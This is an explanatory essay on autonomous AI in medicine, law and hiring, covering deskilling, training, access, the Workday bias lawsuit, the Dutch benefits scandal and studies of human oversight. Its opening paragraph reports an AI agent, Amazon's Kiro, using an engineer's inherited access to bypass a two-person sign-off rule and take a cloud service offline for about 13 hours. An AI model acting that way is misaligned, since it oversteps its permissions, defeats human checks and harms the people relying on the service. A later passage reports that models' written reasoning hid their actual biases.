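Blame for an autonomous system's error should depend on how much the person could see, stop and undo. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined 695 reported failures of AI agents and concluded that this level of control depends on how an organization deploys the agent, not only on the model. In one incident, Amazon's Kiro agent inherited an engineer's access rights, bypassed a rule that two people must sign off changes, and took a cloud service offline in mainland China for about 13 hours. It would be unfair to blame the people whose sign-off was bypassed, just as it would be unfair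 to blame two doctors for a prescription that software sent without their approval. News reports are an uneven sample, so the study cannot show how often such failures happen.

### What happens to skill

Bainbridge argued that operators who mostly watch a machine lose the skills they need when it fails. The most discussed recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark suspicious spots on the screen while the doctor worked. The doctors then used it for only some examinations, so the researchers could compare unaided examinations from before and after its introduction.

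In the three months before, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of unaided examinations (226 of 795). In the three months after, the rate was 22.4 per cent (145 of 648), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies each, so inexperience does not explain the fall.

The doctors may have come to rely on the software to show them where to look. But the study was observational, and other things changed. The total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, including 734 with AI, which suggests a heavier workload. The doctors also found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of the examinations with AI, less than they had found unaided before. Loss of skill might explain part of that, but so might fatigue or a different mix of patients. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built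 up over thousands of examinations. The doctors may instead have been paying less attention, which would be easier to reverse. The result justifies a trial that tests the same doctors without AI at regular intervals, but it is weak evidence for a general claim about professions.

If the effect is real, it counts against the view that keeping a person in charge protects professional skill, because the Polish software was purely advisory. A doctor always held the instrument, decided what to remove and signed the report.

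### Where later experts come from

Trainees may never acquire the skills that experienced doctors risk losing. Bainbridge noticed in 1983 that the people then monitoring automated plants had learned by running such plants by hand, and that their successors would not. Professions have the same problem if routine cases disappear. A trainee radiologist looks at thousands of normal X-rays to learn how much healthy chests vary, and these are the images that ChestLink removes from the radiologist's workload. A trainee solicitor learns what a sound claim looks like partly by drafting small ones.

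Even a machine with almost no autonomy can deprive trainees of practice. Matthew Beane studied surgical trainees in *Shadow Learning* (2019). In open surgery, the surgeon needs a trainee's hands, so trainees take part from early on. A surgical robot only reproduces the surgeon's movements, but it lets a senior surgeon at a console do nearly the whole operation without a trainee's help. Most trainees in the study therefore mainly watched. Those who became competent often did so by bending the rules, for example by specializing earlier than their programme intended.

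Past cases can still be used for training, which is a partial answer. A hospital can give trainees old X-rays with known outcomes and tell them immediately whether they were right, which rarely happens in ordinary work. Pilots train for engine failures in simulators because real ones are too rare and too dangerous to learn from.

Paying for training is the harder problem. Suppose a trainee needs to read 4,000 chest X-rays at five minutes each, which takes 333 hours (both figures are only for illustration). If the hospital needs those reports anyway, the trainee's practice partly pays for itself. If software has already written them, the hospital pays for 333 hours of work, plus a supervisor's time, and its only return is a better radiologist in a few years, who may then take a job elsewhere. Each hospital would therefore prefer another one to do the training. The fall in young people's employment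 in exposed occupations is consistent with this, although it has other possible causes.

Professions are better placed than most occupations to solve this because they control entry. A licensing body can require every new radiologist to have read a certain number of images unaided, and a government can pay for it, as many already pay for hospital training. One option Utah officials suggested to the medical board would license AI much like a physician, after a "digital residency" under state supervision.

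### Access and harder cases

The main defence of autonomous systems in the professions is that many people get no professional help. Doctronic's proposal cites a report that all but five of Utah's counties have too few primary care doctors in at least some areas. Nolla charges as little as $4.99 a month. In England, the Law Society Gazette reported that the SRA's chief executive, Paul Philip, justified Garfield's authorization by the number of people and small businesses that struggle to get legal services. People who struggle to get professional help may have no alternative to software that errs in 5 per cent of cases.

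The best evidence for this comes from eye screening. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* mentions the ACCESS trial, in which all the young people with diabetes who were offered autonomous AI screening at the clinic completed their eye examination, compared with 22 per cent of those referred to an eye doctor. A test with a sensitivity of 87 per cent that everyone takes finds far more disease than a perfect examination that a fifth of patients attend. Patients benefit only if treatment follows, however, and 64 per cent of the young people with an abnormal AI result went on to see a specialist.

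Access is a less straightforward benefit in law, because a lawsuit has another side. Garfield makes it cheaper for a business to pursue a debt, including one the customer disputes, and it does not act for the customer. This is an improvement if the claims mostly recover money that people owe and could pay, but businesses gain access at customers' expense if many people pay doubtful claims because they cannot afford advice.

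Supporters also expect autonomy to free professionals for harder work. Nolla hopes that dermatologists with fewer acne patients will spend more time on patients at risk of skin cancer. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz imagines doctors managing thousands more patients than they can today, but doctors nominally responsible for that many would have less time for each and come closer to Elish's crumple zone. The Swedish mammography trial is encouraging because reading took much less work and found more cancers, though a radiologist still looked at every image.

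A doctor who sees only the patients that software could not handle has no easy appointments and no longer sees the ordinary patients who make an unusual one stand out. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* notes that removing the clinician from the process also deprives a system of the continual feedback that clinicians' corrections would provide.

Utah could test much of this because it already requires monthly reports from the companies. It could offer the service to a random half of applicants and compare the health of both groups a year later, including how many stopped taking their medicine. This would be a better measure than agreement with doctors, which assumes that their present practice is correct and leaves out people who never see a doctor. Appointment records would show whether dermatologists in the state saw more suspicious moles or just fewer patients. The training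 question will take longest to answer because it requires testing newly qualified doctors without AI and comparing them with doctors who qualified before AI arrived. Hospitals would have to begin soon, while there are still enough doctors from the earlier group to test.

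## How automated decisions can discriminate without anyone seeing it

A job applicant rejected by a screening program usually gets an unsigned email and may never learn that a program was involved, whereas a patient in Utah whose prescription goes wrong can at least find a doctor's name on the label. Critics who call such screening hidden discrimination are claiming both that the program treats some people unfairly and that nobody can see it happening. Either claim can be true without the other. An employer that publishes a rule against hiring anyone over 50 discriminates openly, while a secret scoring formula may treat every group alike.

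### Intent, impact and proof

Discrimination law distinguishes intended unequal treatment from disparate impact. A bank that tells its programmers to take ten points off every woman's score intends to treat women worse. A police force that requires recruits to be 180 cm tall may not intend to disadvantage women, but the rule excludes far more women than men. Under the disparate-impact doctrine, the force has to show that the job requires that height.

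Software has no intentions, so most complaints about it concern disparate impact, although designers can still use group membership as an input, as happened in the Netherlands. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), a worker suing over age has to prove a significant disparity, the specific practice behind it, and a causal link between the two. A rejected applicant normally starts with one email and no evidence on any of these points.

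### Three kinds of opacity

In *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell identifies three reasons people cannot see how a program reaches its results, each of which hinders a different remedy.

A company may keep its program secret to protect it from competitors or to stop people from gaming it. This secrecy mainly obstructs legal challenges, because a plaintiff cannot identify a practice that the company won't disclose. A court can order disclosure, so this kind of opacity is the easiest to remove, at least for someone who already has grounds to sue.

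Most people also lack the expertise to read code or statistics. Disclosure does little for an applicant who receives 40 pages of formulas, and a recruiter who has to review the program's output may lack the expertise too. This weakens the personal appeal, in which an applicant corrects a mistake or explains an unusual circumstance. A plain explanation or an expert's help can restore that appeal.

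Finally, a learned model may be too complex for anyone to understand, including the engineers who built it. Burrell gives the example of a neural network that recognizes handwritten digits. Its internal steps do not correspond to the loops and strokes a person would use to describe a 6. This makes the model hard to fix, because an engineer cannot delete an unfair rule that exists only as a pattern across thousands of weights.

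An auditor can test a complex model without understanding how it works, by feeding in many applications and comparing the results. But this requires access to the model, which secrecy prevents, and people who know how to run the test. Complexity, secrecy and a lack of expertise therefore make discrimination harder to detect in combination than separately.

### A career gap as a proxy

A program can disadvantage a group without any information about who belongs to it. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two equally qualified groups, A and B, apply for jobs. The program rejects anyone with a gap of more than a year in their employment history and accepts half of the rest. Ten per cent of applicants in group A have such a gap, compared with 30 per cent in group B, perhaps because more people in group B have looked after children or recovered from an illness.

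The program accepts 450 people from group A (half of 900) and 350 from group B (half of 700). The acceptance rates are 45 and 35 per cent, a ratio of 0.78. The four-fifths rule, a US guideline from 1978, generally treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, but it is only a rule of thumb. If each group had 20 applicants and the program accepted nine and seven, the ratio would also be 0.78, yet chance could easily explain the difference.

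The career gap works as a proxy, a permitted piece of information that partly reveals a forbidden one. An applicant with a gap has a 75 per cent chance of belonging to group B, compared with 50 per cent for all applicants. Deleting the group column from the data would not change the program's decisions, because the program never used it. It would also make the problem harder to find, because the two rates can't be calculated without that column.

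The ratio stays at 0.7 ÷ 0.9 whatever share of the remaining applicants the program accepts, so accepting more of them doesn't help either. If the employer dropped the rule and accepted 40 per cent of everyone, it would still fill 800 jobs, with 400 people from each group. The employer would lose nothing by this if gaps don't affect how well people work. If people with gaps did the job worse, the employer would have a defence, and the dispute would then be about how much worse.

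If a company's recruiters disliked career gaps, a program that learns from its past hiring will learn to penalize them, even if nobody writes a rule to do so. In a large model, the penalty may be spread over dates, job titles and phrases that no engineer would recognize as signs of a career gap.

### What removing the person adds

A recruiter who applied the gap rule by hand would produce the same 45 and 35 per cent, so the discrimination in this example comes from the rule. Removing the recruiter can still make the discrimination worse. An applicant can ask a recruiter for reasons and explain that the gap was a year of chemotherapy. A recruiter who has rejected eleven mothers in a month may also begin to question the rule. An employer can partly replace these checks by analysing the program's results, but only if it assigns someone to do so.

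Removing people also makes it easier to apply one rule everywhere. Suppose each applicant has a 35 per cent chance of being accepted by each of ten employers. If the employers decide independently, the chance that all ten reject a given applicant is 0.65 to the tenth power, or about 1.3 per cent. If all ten use the same fixed model, they all make the same decision about each applicant, so 35 per cent of applicants are accepted everywhere and 65 per cent are rejected everywhere. The average is 3.5 acceptances per applicant in both cases, and no single employer would notice the difference, because each one still accepts 35 per cent.

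This happens even if the employers share only the career-gap rule, rather than a whole model, and judge everyone else independently. All ten then reject the same 30.1 per cent of group B and the same 10.1 per cent of group A. Almost all of these people have a career gap.

Real employers fall between these extremes. Kim, Garg and colleagues, in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60 per cent of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Buying from different suppliers therefore protects less against shared errors than it seems to. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) studied commercial programs that classify text, speech and images. They found that some inputs were misclassified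 by every program on the market, and that improving individual programs rarely reduced the number of such inputs.

Employers may lose from this too. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that firms can end up with worse hires overall if they all adopt the same algorithm, even when it is more accurate than any one firm's own judgement. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), the philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that an arbitrary rule at one employer does limited harm because applicants can go elsewhere, but the same rule across a whole sector can shut people out of work. That is a serious harm even if the people affected belong to no protected group, so uniform rejection and discrimination are best treated as separate problems.

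### Mobley v. Workday

In February 2023, Derek Mobley filed a major American lawsuit about automated hiring against Workday rather than the employers he had applied to. More than 11,500 organizations use Workday's personnel software, and the company says it doesn't hire anyone for them. Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and got none of them. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) relates his account that rejections often came within minutes, and frequently before anyone at the employer had opened his file.

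#### The rulings

Workday replied that it only supplied software that helped customers screen applicants. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint in January 2024 but let Mobley amend it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. In July 2024 Lin allowed the amended claim of disparate impact to proceed, on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, but rejected the claim that Workday had intended to discriminate. The ruling relied on Mobley's allegation that employers delegate the rejection of applicants to the software, which was therefore "participating in the decision-making process" and not just carrying out employers' criteria by rote.

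In May 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California provisionally let Mobley represent other applicants aged 40 and over, going back to September 2020. The test at this stage is lenient, close to asking whether the allegations are plausible. The main consequence is that other applicants receive notice and can join, and more than 15,000 have done so. Labor and Employment Law Insights reports that Workday told the court its customers had rejected about 1.1 billion applications through its system in the period.

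Workday then argued that the federal age discrimination law protects employees, but not job applicants, against disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts had taken that view, HR Dive reports. Lin disagreed in March 2026 and in July refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

In June 2026, Lin also allowed claims under Californian law from applicants outside the state, because Workday allegedly runs the tools from its headquarters there. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that the same ruling allowed a claim about proxies for disability to proceed. One plaintiff, a cancer survivor with asthma, alleges that the software can infer such conditions from employment gaps and medical leave. The invented example uses the same mechanism, but the ruling does not show that Workday's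 software does. Duane Morris lawyers point out that Workday had contested only whether the plaintiff could add the allegation to the case, not whether it was sufficient.

In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked to turn the case into a class action covering race, sex, age and disability. They allege that Workday trains its software on information about employers' existing staff, which could reproduce old biases. They also allege that Mobley's degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college, could have revealed his race. Workday denies using employers' data in this way and says its tools assess only qualifications. In November it asked Lin to refuse the class action and to break up the existing age group. Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

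#### How far people were involved

The two sides disagree about whether people at the employers made the decisions. One tool, Candidate Skills Match, compares an applicant's skills with the job advertisement and rates the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Customers can switch it off or ignore it. Workday says its AI cannot reject anyone unless the employer takes some part, but it advertised "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward" on its website. Lin held in 2025 that this disagreement was not decisive, since software can play a part in a decision without making the final rejection.

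That seems right, because a ranking affects applicants unequally. Suppose a recruiter receives 500 applications, sorts them by match and reads the top 50. For those 50 people the tool is advisory. Nobody opens the other 450 files, so for those applicants the tool is autonomous, even though the recruiter makes every appointment. The trial would have to establish whether Workday's customers used the tool this way, and Workday wants that decided separately for each employer.

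#### What the numbers can prove

According to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), the plaintiffs cite testimony that people submitted 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and employers made 27 million offers. About 7.6 per cent of applications therefore led to an offer. If each of Mobley's 100 applications had independently had that chance, the probability of receiving no offers would be less than one in 2,000. This proves little, because chances vary greatly between people and jobs. An applicant who kept applying for unsuitable posts would have the same record as one whom a biased model kept rejecting.

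Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes a better argument from Workday. The plaintiffs' declarations describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. If the feature caused the rejections, outcomes should differ between the two groups. But most applications fail at any employer, so a real effect could easily go unnoticed in accounts that record only failures. The proper test is to compare the success rates of older and younger applicants with the feature on and off.

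Nobody has made that comparison. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data the company had to hand over contain no ages, and that the expert declined to give an opinion on causation. So more than three years into the case, the parties apparently cannot calculate a four-fifths ratio for its central claim. Burrell's scheme does not cover this obstacle. Even if the company published its code and explained it perfectly, nobody could see the disparity without the ages of the people it scored.

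Public authorities are unlikely to fill the gap soon. The federal employment agency, the EEOC, filed a brief supporting Mobley but had never brought a case of its own over an employer's use of AI, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). In April 2025 President Trump ordered the agency and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in enforcement, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports. That leaves private lawsuits, which Claims Journal notes are rare, possibly because many applicants don't know that an employer used AI.

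### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, by contrast, officials clearly took the decisions. From 2013 to 2019, the tax authority's benefits office used a program called the risk classification model to choose which applications for childcare benefit to check. The program learned from earlier applications and gave each new one a risk score. For at least part of that time, one of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, so the designers had put nationality itself into the model rather than a proxy for it.

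An official reviewed the applications with the highest scores by hand but, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), was not told why the program had scored them highly. Officials then asked parents for documents, stopped payments and demanded money back. They read the law as requiring parents to repay a whole year's benefit over small faults, such as a missing signature or an unpaid part of their own contribution. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading until October 2019. Many parents owed tens of thousands of euros, and officials refused payment plans to those they classed as having acted intentionally or with gross negligence.

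Parents could not see the grounds either. They received letters requesting evidence without specifying what was missing, and when some later asked for their files, officials gave them largely blacked-out pages.

#### Why review did not help

It may seem surprising that so many reviewers failed to correct a biased program. Part of the explanation is that the program chose whom to check, and a reviewer sees only the files that arrive. Suppose 20 per cent of applications contain a mistake, equally among citizens and non-citizens, and there are 1,000 applicants in each group. If the program sends 100 citizens and 300 non-citizens for review, perfectly accurate officials will find 20 mistakes among the citizens and 60 among the non-citizens. Every finding is correct, and non-citizens still suffer three times as many penalties. If the program then learns from the number of mistakes found per applicant,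 instead of per check, it will conclude that non-citizens are three times as risky. (These numbers are invented.)

Under the harsh repayment rule, even a conscientious official who found a missing signature would have confirmed the demand, much as Michigan's investigators confirmed findings that relied on averaged wages.

Many victims were not selected by the model. Officials also investigated whole childminding agencies and stopped the benefits of all their clients. In 2014 they did this to about 300 families who used one agency in Eindhoven, acting on suspicions about the agency rather than on risk scores. In March 2017 the office's own legal adviser, Sandra Palmen, warned in a memo that the office had treated these parents wrongly and should compensate them. Her managers did not act on the memo, and she lacked the authority to change the practice herself.

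The Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded in 2020 that the office had used nationality unlawfully and in a discriminatory way, both in the model and in officials' own searches for organized fraud. The authority later imposed a fine of €2.75 million. The parliamentary inquiry report *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020) blamed ministers, officials, parliament and the courts, and the government resigned in January 2021.

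The program was supervised under the intervention criterion, because officials had the authority and time to change the result, though they lacked the information to question its selection. It is therefore a mistake to cite the scandal, as people often do, as a warning about autonomous systems. The program's selection of people to check was discriminatory, and the reasons for it were opaque, but the ruinous penalties came from people applying a rule with the courts' approval.

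### The right to an explanation

The parents in the Dutch case needed to know the grounds for the decisions about them. In February 2025, the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) on how much a company must tell someone about an automated decision. A mobile phone company had refused a woman, whom the judgment calls CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her not creditworthy enough.

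CK asked how the assessment worked. The company told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and the information it supplied suggested that her credit was very good. An Austrian court found this explanation inadequate in 2019, but the city authorities in Vienna refused to enforce the decision because they thought the company had told her enough.

The Viennese court hearing CK's complaint appointed an expert, who proposed that she receive at least the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the intervals within which different data got the same value. The expert also proposed that the company list scores produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

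The Court of Justice instead held that CK has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a formula alone nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because most people could not use either. She must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how. One suitable method may be to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. In the earlier example, the employer might tell an applicant that it would have considered her further without the 14-month gap in her employment.

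The judgment addresses all of Burrell's kinds of opacity to some degree. It requires explanations in plain language, which addresses lack of expertise. The Court also says that complexity does not relieve a company of its duty to explain. If a company claims trade secrecy, it must submit the alleged secrets to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides what the person may see. An Austrian provision that ruled out access whenever disclosure would endanger a trade secret was therefore incompatible with EU law.

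The Court ties this right to the purpose of Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers solely automated decisions, because people can't contest a decision whose grounds they don't know. Given that purpose, the right applies fully only to automated decisions in the legal sense. An employer whose recruiters make real use of a score, but don't draw on it too strongly, may not owe this explanation. Applicants could therefore learn less about the program when a person is involved in the decision.

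A second limit of explanations, which matters more for discrimination, is that each one concerns only one person. An applicant who learns that she was rejected because of a career gap can ask the employer to reconsider, but she does not learn that 30 per cent of her group have such a gap, compared with 10 per cent of the other group. Disparate impact is a difference between groups, so even a perfect explanation of every decision would not reveal it unless somebody analysed the decisions together.

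### Audits of hiring models

Researchers usually test for this kind of discrimination by giving a model many CVs that differ only in the name and comparing the scores. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (2025), An, Huang and colleagues had five models score about 361,000 CVs with randomly assigned identities. Among equally qualified candidates, the models scored women higher than men, and Black men lower than white men. At a typical cut-off, these differences would change the chance of being hired by about one to three percentage points.

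David Rozado (2025) asked 22 models to choose between pairs of CVs for 70 occupations. They picked the woman about 57 per cent of the time and the candidate who came first in the prompt about 63 per cent of the time, so the order of the CVs mattered more than the sex of the applicant. An employer could fix the order effect by shuffling the CVs, but would have to discover it first.

The results depend heavily on what the prompt contains. Karvonen and Marks, in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), found that an instruction not to discriminate removed the bias in simple tests, but the bias returned when they added realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture and a request to accept only the top tenth of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates. The models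 could also infer race from a candidate's college, the kind of inference the plaintiffs attribute to Workday.

These biases did not appear in the reasoning the models wrote before answering. This is a problem for the right to an explanation, because an employer could pass on a fluent, seemingly sincere justification that has little to do with the principles "actually applied". Karvonen and Marks had more success by finding the models' internal directions for race and sex and neutralizing them, which reduced the differences to below 2.5 points in every test. Complexity is therefore less of an obstacle than when Burrell wrote, at least for researchers with access to a model's internals.

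Some biases have no obvious connection with protected groups. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) found that models favoured CVs they had written themselves. In their simulations, applicants who used the employer's model to write their CV were 23 to 60 per cent more likely to make the shortlist than equally qualified people who wrote their own. If older applicants use such tools less, whether a model wrote the CV would become a proxy for age.

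The studies agree that names and similar cues can change the result, but disagree on who benefits. They also used models from 2024 and 2025 that companies have since replaced, and mostly tested the model alone rather than an employer's whole hiring process. Their percentages are therefore poor guides to what a given employer's software does now. Recruiters may not correct the software's bias. In an experiment by Wilson and colleagues (2025), 528 people chose between candidates with the help of a deliberately biased AI and followed its racial preferences in up to 90 per cent of cases.

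Swapping names also misses an important kind of discrimination. The program that rejects everyone with a career gap would pass such an audit, since it ignores names and both versions of each CV have the same gap. To find its effect, auditors have to compare real outcomes across groups.

Since 2023, New York City has required employers to have an independent auditor calculate selection rates by sex and race for automated hiring tools each year, and to publish the ratios. The law leaves out age and disability, so it would not have helped with most of Mobley's case. It also covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion, which the city interprets narrowly. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools qualify, and if a recruiter makes the final choice, they can easily conclude that the tools don't. Wright and colleagues, in *Null Compliance* (2024), checked 391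 employers and found published audits from only 18.

Enforcement has also been weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller examined the city's review of 32 companies. City officials had found one case of possible non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 among the same companies. Both had access to the same public websites, so neither secrecy nor complexity prevented the officials from seeing the problem in this instance.

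## Whether human decision-makers discriminate less

A biased program is a reason to keep people in charge only if people would treat the same applicants more fairly. Lawsuits and audits rarely settle this, because they examine the software and not the recruiters it replaced. Answering the question requires comparing people deciding alone, people supervising a program, and a program deciding alone, and few studies cover all three.

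People deciding alone do not set a high standard for fairness. In a 2004 experiment, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered American job advertisements with invented CVs. CVs with typically white names received 50 per cent more callbacks than those with typically Black names. Patrick Kline and colleagues later sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large American companies and found a smaller gap in callback rates, of about two percentage points. A minority of the companies accounted for much of it.

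### Algorithms compared with people

Mortgage lending makes it unusually easy to test for discrimination in pricing. Two government-sponsored companies, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, guarantee many American mortgages against default. They charge lenders a fee based on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house. A lender that has paid for the guarantee loses little if the borrower defaults, so it has no credit-risk reason to charge different rates to two borrowers with the same score and relative loan size.

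In the working paper *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (2019), Bartlett, Morse and colleagues used this to compare such borrowers. Latino and Black borrowers paid 0.079 percentage points more interest on home-purchase loans, which is about $237 a year on a $300,000 mortgage. Lenders that priced loans by algorithm, often called FinTech lenders, overcharged them too. The working paper is the source of a widely repeated claim that algorithms discriminate 40 per cent less than face-to-face lenders. In the published version (2022), the gap at FinTech lenders was similar to the gap elsewhere for mortgages guaranteed by Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, and smaller only for some loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration.

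The working paper also estimated that discrimination led lenders to reject at least 740,000 minority applications between 2009 and 2015, but it found no discrimination in FinTech lenders' approvals. Removing the loan officer may therefore have helped minority applicants get loans without making those loans cheaper. Bartlett and colleagues suggest that algorithms set higher prices where competition is weak, or for borrowers who seem unlikely to compare offers. An algorithm can do this without knowing anyone's race, and the lender gains whether a person or a program sets the price.

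These results compare kinds of lender more than they compare people and machines. Conventional lenders also use software, FinTech lenders also have staff, and borrowers choose where to apply. The interest rate is only part of a loan's price. Neil Bhutta and Aurel Hizmo (2021) examined federally insured mortgages and found that minority borrowers paid higher rates but correspondingly less in upfront charges, so the rates alone may exaggerate the discrimination. That objection applies to both kinds of lender, so it casts more doubt on the size of the gap than on the comparison between them.

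#### Interviews by a voice agent

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports a field experiment with a stronger design but a narrower question. A recruitment firm in the Philippines was hiring customer-service staff for American and European clients. It randomly assigned 67,056 eligible applications to an interview with a recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. In every group, a recruiter decided whether to offer a job after reviewing the interview and a standardized test.

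The firm made offers to 9.73 per cent of applicants assigned to the voice agent and 8.70 per cent of those assigned to a recruiter. The share of applicants who were hired and still in the job a month after starting was also higher with the voice agent (5.42 against 4.62 per cent). In a revised version, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that the productivity of the people hired did not fall. The higher offer rate therefore did not come from the voice agent making weak applicants look good.

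The evidence on bias comes from a survey. Among applicants assigned to the voice agent, 3.30 per cent said the interviewer had discriminated against them because of their gender, compared with 5.98 per cent of those assigned to a recruiter. The difference is statistically significant, but only 62 people in the voice-agent group and 22 in the recruiter group reported discrimination, and only 14 per cent of the applicants who received the survey completed it. Applicants may also feel fairly treated even if a voice agent understands some accents better than others. The main results pool men and women, so they cannot show whether women's chances improved relative to men's.

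There is still a plausible reason to expect less bias. The voice agent covered at least ten of the fourteen possible topics in half of its interviews, while recruiters did so in a quarter of theirs. A more uniform interview gives an interviewer less opportunity to cut short a conversation with someone they dislike. On the other hand, recruiters gave more weight to the language test when the voice agent had done the interview, so any unfairness in that test would matter more. (Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the firm after the study ended.)

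Because recruiters made every decision, the experiment did not test an AI that chooses whom to hire. The evidence on such systems is mixed. *Computer says 'no'* (2023) describes a field study by Pisanelli in which automated CV screening cut the gender gap in interview invitations by almost two thirds compared with recruiters. But Wilson and Caliskan's *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (2025) found serious discrimination in a simulation, especially against Black men. According to the University of Washington, the three models they tested preferred white-associated names 85 per cent of the time and female-associated names only 11 per cent. The CV audits showed that other models favour women. An employer therefore cannot infer from the record of one program or recruiter how another will behave.

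### People who check a program's advice

Most employers and lenders that use such programs keep a person in the process, so it matters more whether that person removes the program's bias. Two experiments suggest that people often do not, but there is evidence from a county child-welfare office that they can.

The first is the University of Washington hiring experiment mentioned earlier, which used a deliberately biased AI. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, gave American participants five CVs at a time and asked them to choose three people for interview. Two of the candidates were white men, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, and the fifth was plainly unqualified. Anyone who rejected the fifth candidate therefore had to choose two people from one group and one from the other. For well-paid jobs, participants favoured the white candidates 49 per cent of the time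 when they had no advice. The figure rose to 90 per cent when a simulated AI recommended only white candidates, and fell to 9 per cent when it recommended only the others. When the advice was less extreme, participants' choices shifted by about as much as the AI was biased.

Participants who thought the recommendations were poor still shifted towards them in some conditions, and hiring experience made no clear difference. But the researchers had designed the four qualified CVs to be equally good, so nothing in the CVs gave participants a reason to reject the advice. Each participant also saw the extreme advice only once. A recommendation to interview two good candidates looks reasonable by itself, and its bias becomes visible only over many decisions.

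#### Professionals in Italy and Germany

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports a larger experiment that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran with people whose jobs involve such choices. The researchers first had 528 members of the public add up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes, and decide how much of a borrowed stake to return to a lender. They used the results to train programs that predicted who would do well. A "fair" version ignored gender and nationality, while a "generic" version used both and favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

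Next, 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals each considered 12 pairs of these people and chose one from each pair. Their pay depended on how the people they chose had performed. One group decided alone, another had the fair program's advice and a third had the generic program's. The researchers told the third group that relying on the program might lead them to discriminate, but they followed its advice as readily as the second group followed the fair program's.

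Without advice, the professionals chose women somewhat more often than comparable men. With the fair program this preference disappeared, and with the generic program it turned into a preference for men. The fair program did not remove their preference for one nationality over the other. The professionals' stated preferences influenced their choices about as much with a program as without one, so they added their own bias to any bias in the program's advice. The EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

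Gaudeul and colleagues do not call this automation bias, because the professionals followed the advice rather weakly. Even when a program graded one candidate clearly higher, they chose that candidate only about 55 per cent of the time, barely above chance. Most would have earned more by always following either program. Their weak supervision let through some of the program's bias and lost much of its accuracy.

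#### Child-welfare screening in Allegheny County

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, a program has used county records to give them a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the authorities will eventually remove the child from home. Workers can override the score, although the highest scores make an investigation the default.

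*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared the workers' decisions with those the score alone would have produced. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the analysis after the county supplied better data, and found much the same result. The table gives the corrected figures from a summary by one of the researchers, GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022).

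| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score alone (hypothetical) | 68% | 50% | 18 |
| Workers who see the score | 50% | 43% | 7 |
| Workers before the score existed | n/a | n/a | 9 |

Following the score alone would have meant investigating more families of both races, which by itself can widen the gap between them. But with the workers' decisions, the ratio between the races also falls, from 1.36 to 1.16, so the lower total does not fully explain the narrower gap.

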